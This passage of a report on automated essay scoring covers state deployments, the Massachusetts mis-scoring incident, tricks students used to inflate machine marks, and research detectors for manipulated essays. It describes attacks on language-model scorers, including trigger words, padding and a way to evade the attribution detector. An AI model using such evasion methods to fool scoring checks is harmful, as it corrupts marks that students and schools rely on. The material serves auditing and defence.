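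The evaluation should also count how many pass/fail decisions change when the machine replaces the human raters. Suppose the pass mark is 4 out of 6 and the machine differs from the human raters by one point on 10% of essays. If all these differences are between 5 and 6, no result changes, but if they are all between 3 and 4, one candidate in ten gets the wrong result, assuming the human raters are right. QWK would be similar in both cases.

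### Who marks the essays

Several American states use machines to mark essays in their school tests. They call these programs "engines" and publish little about their design, so findings about SkipFlow or BERT may not apply to them. Ohio completed its move to machine scoring for all state tests in spring 2018, according to the Ohio Department of Education's *Machine Scoring Questions and Answers* (2026). The Ohio Department of Education's *Ohio's Machine-Scoring Process*, updated in January 2026, describes how people check the engine:

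1. Human scorers mark all the responses from a trial of each new question. For 2,500 of them, a second person gives a mark and a third resolves any disagreement.
2. The contractor, Cambium, trains the engine on 2,000 of these responses and keeps about 500 to check it.
3. During the real test, people also mark the first 500 responses, and 25% of responses over the whole testing period.
4. School districts receive the results and can request a rescore.

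In the second step, Cambium adjusts the engine if it disagrees with the human scorers on the 500 responses, and after several adjustments those responses are no longer an independent test. The first 500 responses from the real test are better evidence because the engine was not adjusted using them. Ohio should also publish which mark counts when a human scorer and the engine disagree.

A March 2018 version of this document, published by Columbus City Schools (2018), already includes the 25% check. Singla and colleagues therefore exaggerated in 2021 when they described Ohio as scoring essays without any human intervention.

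Other states mix human and machine marking differently. In Massachusetts, people mark 10% of essays after the machine does. Texas aims to send 25% of responses to people, according to the Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study*. Some are chosen at random, and others are responses that the engine scores with low confidence or labels as unusual. In New Jersey, a machine alone marked about 90% of essays in one recent year, according to a state spokesperson quoted by ClassCloud, an education company's newsletter.

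Some states have paused machine scoring when their tests changed. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that the state returned to human marking for a year because Cambium's engine had not been trained on a new batch of essay prompts, and that year's human marks would then be used to train it. In Utah, Gough and Jameson (2025) told school administrators in *Elementary Summative Testing Changes for 2024-25* that revised writing tests would have no scores until the fall and that automatic scoring would resume in 2025–26. These pauses are sensible, because an engine's good agreement with human markers on old prompts is weak evidence of how it will score new ones.

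Utah also uses automated scoring where marks matter less. A memo from Lee to Salt Lake City schools lists practice writing tests that are scored entirely by machine. A wrong mark on one of these can mislead a student, but a teacher can correct it before it affects a decision.

ACT (2026) published a technical report on CRASE5, the scoring engine for its university admission essay test. The report covers the engine's training and validation, its results for subgroups of candidates, and its handling of unusual responses. Any testing body should expect this much from a supplier. But ACT describes automated scoring as a way to emulate hand scoring, so even perfect agreement with human marks would not show whether those marks measure the skill that universities care about.

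Language tests have used similar technology for years. In 2021, Singla and colleagues listed Duolingo and Pearson among the companies using deep learning to score candidates. They also reported that many deployed scoring systems were moving towards scoring without human markers.

### Failures and the operators' replies

In July 2025, a teacher in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some students' marks did not fit their essays. According to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a district official re-marked three of them. Two scores were off by one and two points, and the third rose from 0 to 6 out of 7. The state later found errors in about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, or 0.19%. The article also gives the state's estimate that one or two students were affected in each of 145 districts. One of these figures is probably wrong, because 1,400 essays would be nearly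 ten per district.

The state blamed a temporary technical issue. It said that it releases preliminary results so that districts can report problems, and that its contractor, Cognia, had the affected essays rescored by early August. This safeguard worked only because a teacher compared the essays with their marks.

The 10% human check should have found the fault earlier. If the state chose essays at random, people would have read about 140 of the 1,400 affected essays. But an error in 0.19% of essays hardly changes average agreement, so checking only averages would miss it. The Lowell official suggested that marking 10% by hand may not be enough. A larger sample would help, but investigating each large disagreement matters more. A person should also read any normal-length essay that gets a zero, since a mistake there does the most damage.

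ClassCloud reports that the same official reviewed nearly 1,000 essays and found unjustified deductions, including some for quoting the passage without quotation marks. Some deduction may be fair, because the marking scheme in the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System* gives up to three points for standard English conventions. An auditor could test this by adding the missing quotation marks and scoring the essay again. A one-point rise might be reasonable, but a four-point rise would clearly show oversensitivity.

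In Texas, the Dallas school district asked for thousands of tests to be rescored, and about a third of the marks went up. News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports that the higher marks let some students avoid a remedial English class and let one stay in a class period with the basketball team. State officials described their scoring engines as tools with narrow abilities that make scoring more efficient.

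The engine's overall error rate is probably well below a third, because the district presumably submitted the tests whose scores it thought were most likely to rise. Some human marks would also change if another person read the essay. To separate these effects, the state could mix human-marked essays into the rescoring and compare how often scores change in each group.

Utah and Ohio were among the states using automated grading in 2018 (Smith, 2018, *More States Opting To 'Robo-Grade' Student Essays By Computer*). Students in Utah adapted by padding their essays with long quotations from the reading passage or the question, according to a passage from the same story quoted by Ravitch (2018) in *Robo-Grading Student Essays Is Garbage*. A testing official replied that programmers update the code after each new trick and now catch most of them.

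Jordan School District's *Changes to the SAGE Writing Assessment Scoring Engine 2017-2018* describes one such update. The engine began to flag essays if at least 70% of the text was copied from the source material or repeated, and it sent flagged essays from the main test to a human scorer. Ohio similarly requires at least 30% of a response to be the student's own writing. Fixed limits are easy to explain to students, but an essay with 69% copied text is not flagged. An auditor should add copied text in small steps and check whether the mark rises before the essay reaches the limit.

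### Detecting manipulated essays

Updating the code after each trick leaves the scorer exposed until someone notices the next one. Singla and colleagues proposed two detectors that might catch new tricks of a familiar kind. They suggested that people mark only the flagged essays, as a compromise between marking all of them and marking none.

**Attribution patterns.** The first detector looks for trigger words, which tend to have unusually high attributions. The researchers trained a small LSTM to predict whether an essay contains triggers from the sequence of its words' attributions. Its mean accuracy was 94.3% on triggers that were not in the training data. A similar network that used BERT's representation of the text instead of attributions reached only 71% on prompt 2 and 60% on prompt 8.

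Half of the test essays contained triggers, which is far more than in a real exam. With equal halves, we can work out the share of honest essays that the detector wrongly flagged:

false-alarm rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision.

| Essay prompt | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 84% | 99% | 19% |
| 6 | 94% | 90% | 96% | 11% |
| 8 | 99% | 96% | 100% | 4% |

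A detector that flags 19% of honest essays is unlikely to be practical, even with 90% accuracy. Its test triggers also came from the same automated search as its training triggers. A cheat who knew about the detector could search for words that raise the mark without receiving unusual attributions, since IG can give low attributions to words that matter.

**Improbable text.** The second detector looks for essays that a language model finds unlikely. Singla and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, on ordinary essays and computed each essay's perplexity:

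perplexity = exp[−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | earlier words)],

where n is the number of words and p is the probability that the model gives to each word. If every word has a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. A second program, called an isolation forest, learned the normal range of perplexity from ordinary essays alone and flagged essays outside it.

This detector flagged all the BABEL essays, at least 98% of the shuffled ones and 80% to 83% of those with words replaced by similar ones. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary essays, partly because the researchers set it to treat 1% of its training essays as unusual. The published tests did not include essays with false facts or fluent memorised answers. Both can consist of ordinary sentences, so perplexity alone will probably miss them.

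Singla and colleagues then piloted the detectors with a major language-testing company. They asked 3 experts in language testing and 20 paid test-takers to fool the company's scorers, and showed them the earlier attacks. The participants tried nonsense essays, repetition, trigger words, invented words, a second language, bad grammar and repeating parts of the question. The detectors reached an F1 of 0.89 and a recall of 0.92 on most of these strategies, but an F1 of only 0.48 and a recall of 0.52 on bad grammar and repeated parts of the question.

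The second result is less of a failure than it seems. Honest candidates often begin an answer by repeating part of the question, and bad grammar is usually a sign of limited English, which the mark should already reflect. Flagging every such essay would mostly punish people who had done nothing wrong. The pilot was also small, and everyone in it was trying to cheat, so the results don't show how many honest candidates the detectors would flag.

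### How many honest writers a detector flags

Manipulated essays are probably rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. If 100,000 people take a test and 1% submit a manipulated essay, a detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of honest essays will flag 900 manipulated essays and 4,950 honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
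| Manipulated | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Only 15% of the flagged essays are manipulated. The detector would flag about 18,700 honest essays at the 19% false-alarm rate for prompt 2, but only about 890 at a rate of 0.9%, roughly as many as the manipulated essays it catches.

False alarms are also unlikely to be spread evenly across candidates. Misspellings, missing words and unusual grammar make text less probable to a language model, so weak writers and people writing in a second language are at greater risk of being flagged. If the weakest tenth of honest writers received half of the 4,950 false alarms, a quarter of that group would be flagged, compared with 2.8% of other honest writers. An automatic penalty would then lower the marks of many people whose marks are already low and wrongly accuse them of cheating.

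A flag should therefore only send the essay to a human rater, who should not know why it was sent. In the example, raters would read 5,850 flagged essays, including 900 of the manipulated ones. With a random 10% sample, they would read 10,000 essays and reach about 100 manipulated ones. The random sample is still necessary because it can reveal faults that no detector was built to find, such as the one in Massachusetts. Before setting the detector's threshold, the testing body should also measure false alarms separately for each range of marks and each first language.

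### Explanations given to students

A student who receives a low mark will want to know why, and some systems highlight words or sentences as the reason. *ExASAG* (Törnqvist, Mahamud and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system for answers in a university data mining course. A language model judged each answer satisfactory or not, and IG or SHAP selected the sentences that seemed to explain the judgement. These selections were compared with passages that people had chosen for 200 answers. Two selections matched if they shared at least half of their combined words. IG matched in 45% of cases and SHAP in 46%.

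This comparison measures plausibility, not faithfulness, and is hard to interpret even for that. People selected about 50 words per answer, and the course's answers averaged 155 words, so randomly chosen sentences would sometimes match too. The study reports no random baseline.

Talsania and colleagues asked whether graders' explanations reflect how they decided on a mark. They collected 400 gradings of 100 stories, in which tutors gave marks for ten criteria and highlighted passages as evidence. The researchers then tried to reconstruct the total mark from these explanations. Removing the marks for a central criterion lowered the reconstructed total by about 25% on average, but removing highlighted passages had little effect. Talsania and colleagues suggest that tutors may choose passages to justify a mark they have already decided on.

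That may be true, but their formula would produce much the same result even if it were not. For each criterion, it divides the mark by the maximum, assigns that value to every highlighted passage, and averages the values. If a tutor awards 3 out of 4 for description and highlights four passages, the result is 0.75, and it is still 0.75 after three of them are removed. The result can change only when the last passage is removed. The study therefore provides little evidence about why tutors gave their marks, and it did not test machines.

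A testing body can check a machine's explanations by editing the essay. If the explanation attributes a low mark to a weak ending, the testing body should replace the ending with a better one and see whether the mark rises more than it does after a similar improvement elsewhere. This check is especially important when a language model writes the explanation, because fluent reasons may have little to do with the mark. Until a system passes, students should receive their marks for each criterion and a way to request a human re-mark, but they should not be told that the highlighted words caused the result.

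### Duties under the EU AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, systems that evaluate learning outcomes, determine admission to education or evaluate job candidates are high-risk. Their developers must manage risks, use suitable training data, document the system, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The system must also be accurate and robust, including against inputs designed to cause mistakes, which seems to cover trigger words. Organisations that use these systems must assign competent people to oversee them. People significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

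These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for education and employment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review reported the change that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". Essay scorers in use in December 2026 therefore do not have to meet the high-risk requirements yet.

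The act sets no minimum QWK or maximum false-alarm rate, and developers of educational systems generally assess their own compliance. A testing body will still need its own evidence that a scorer is good enough for a particular decision.

### A checklist for the testing body

| Test | Decision it informs |
|---|---|
| Compare machine–human agreement with agreement between two people, and count the results that change at the pass mark | Whether the scorer is accurate enough for this use |
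| Score the same essays twice, then again after harmless edits | Whether a difference of one point between candidates means anything |
| Delete, shuffle and replace parts of essays, and have people mark the altered versions without knowing about the edits | Which criteria the machine can mark and which need a person |
| Search for trigger words and add padding, using random words as a control | Whether the machine can mark alone |
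| Run the detector on honest essays, by range of marks and first language | Whether to use the detector, and at what threshold |
| Have people mark a random sample, every flagged essay and every unexpected zero | Whether to release the results |
| Edit the passages that an explanation cites, and others for comparison | Whether to show students the explanation |
| Repeat the tests after any change to the prompts, the marking scheme or the scorer | Whether to return to human marking for a time |
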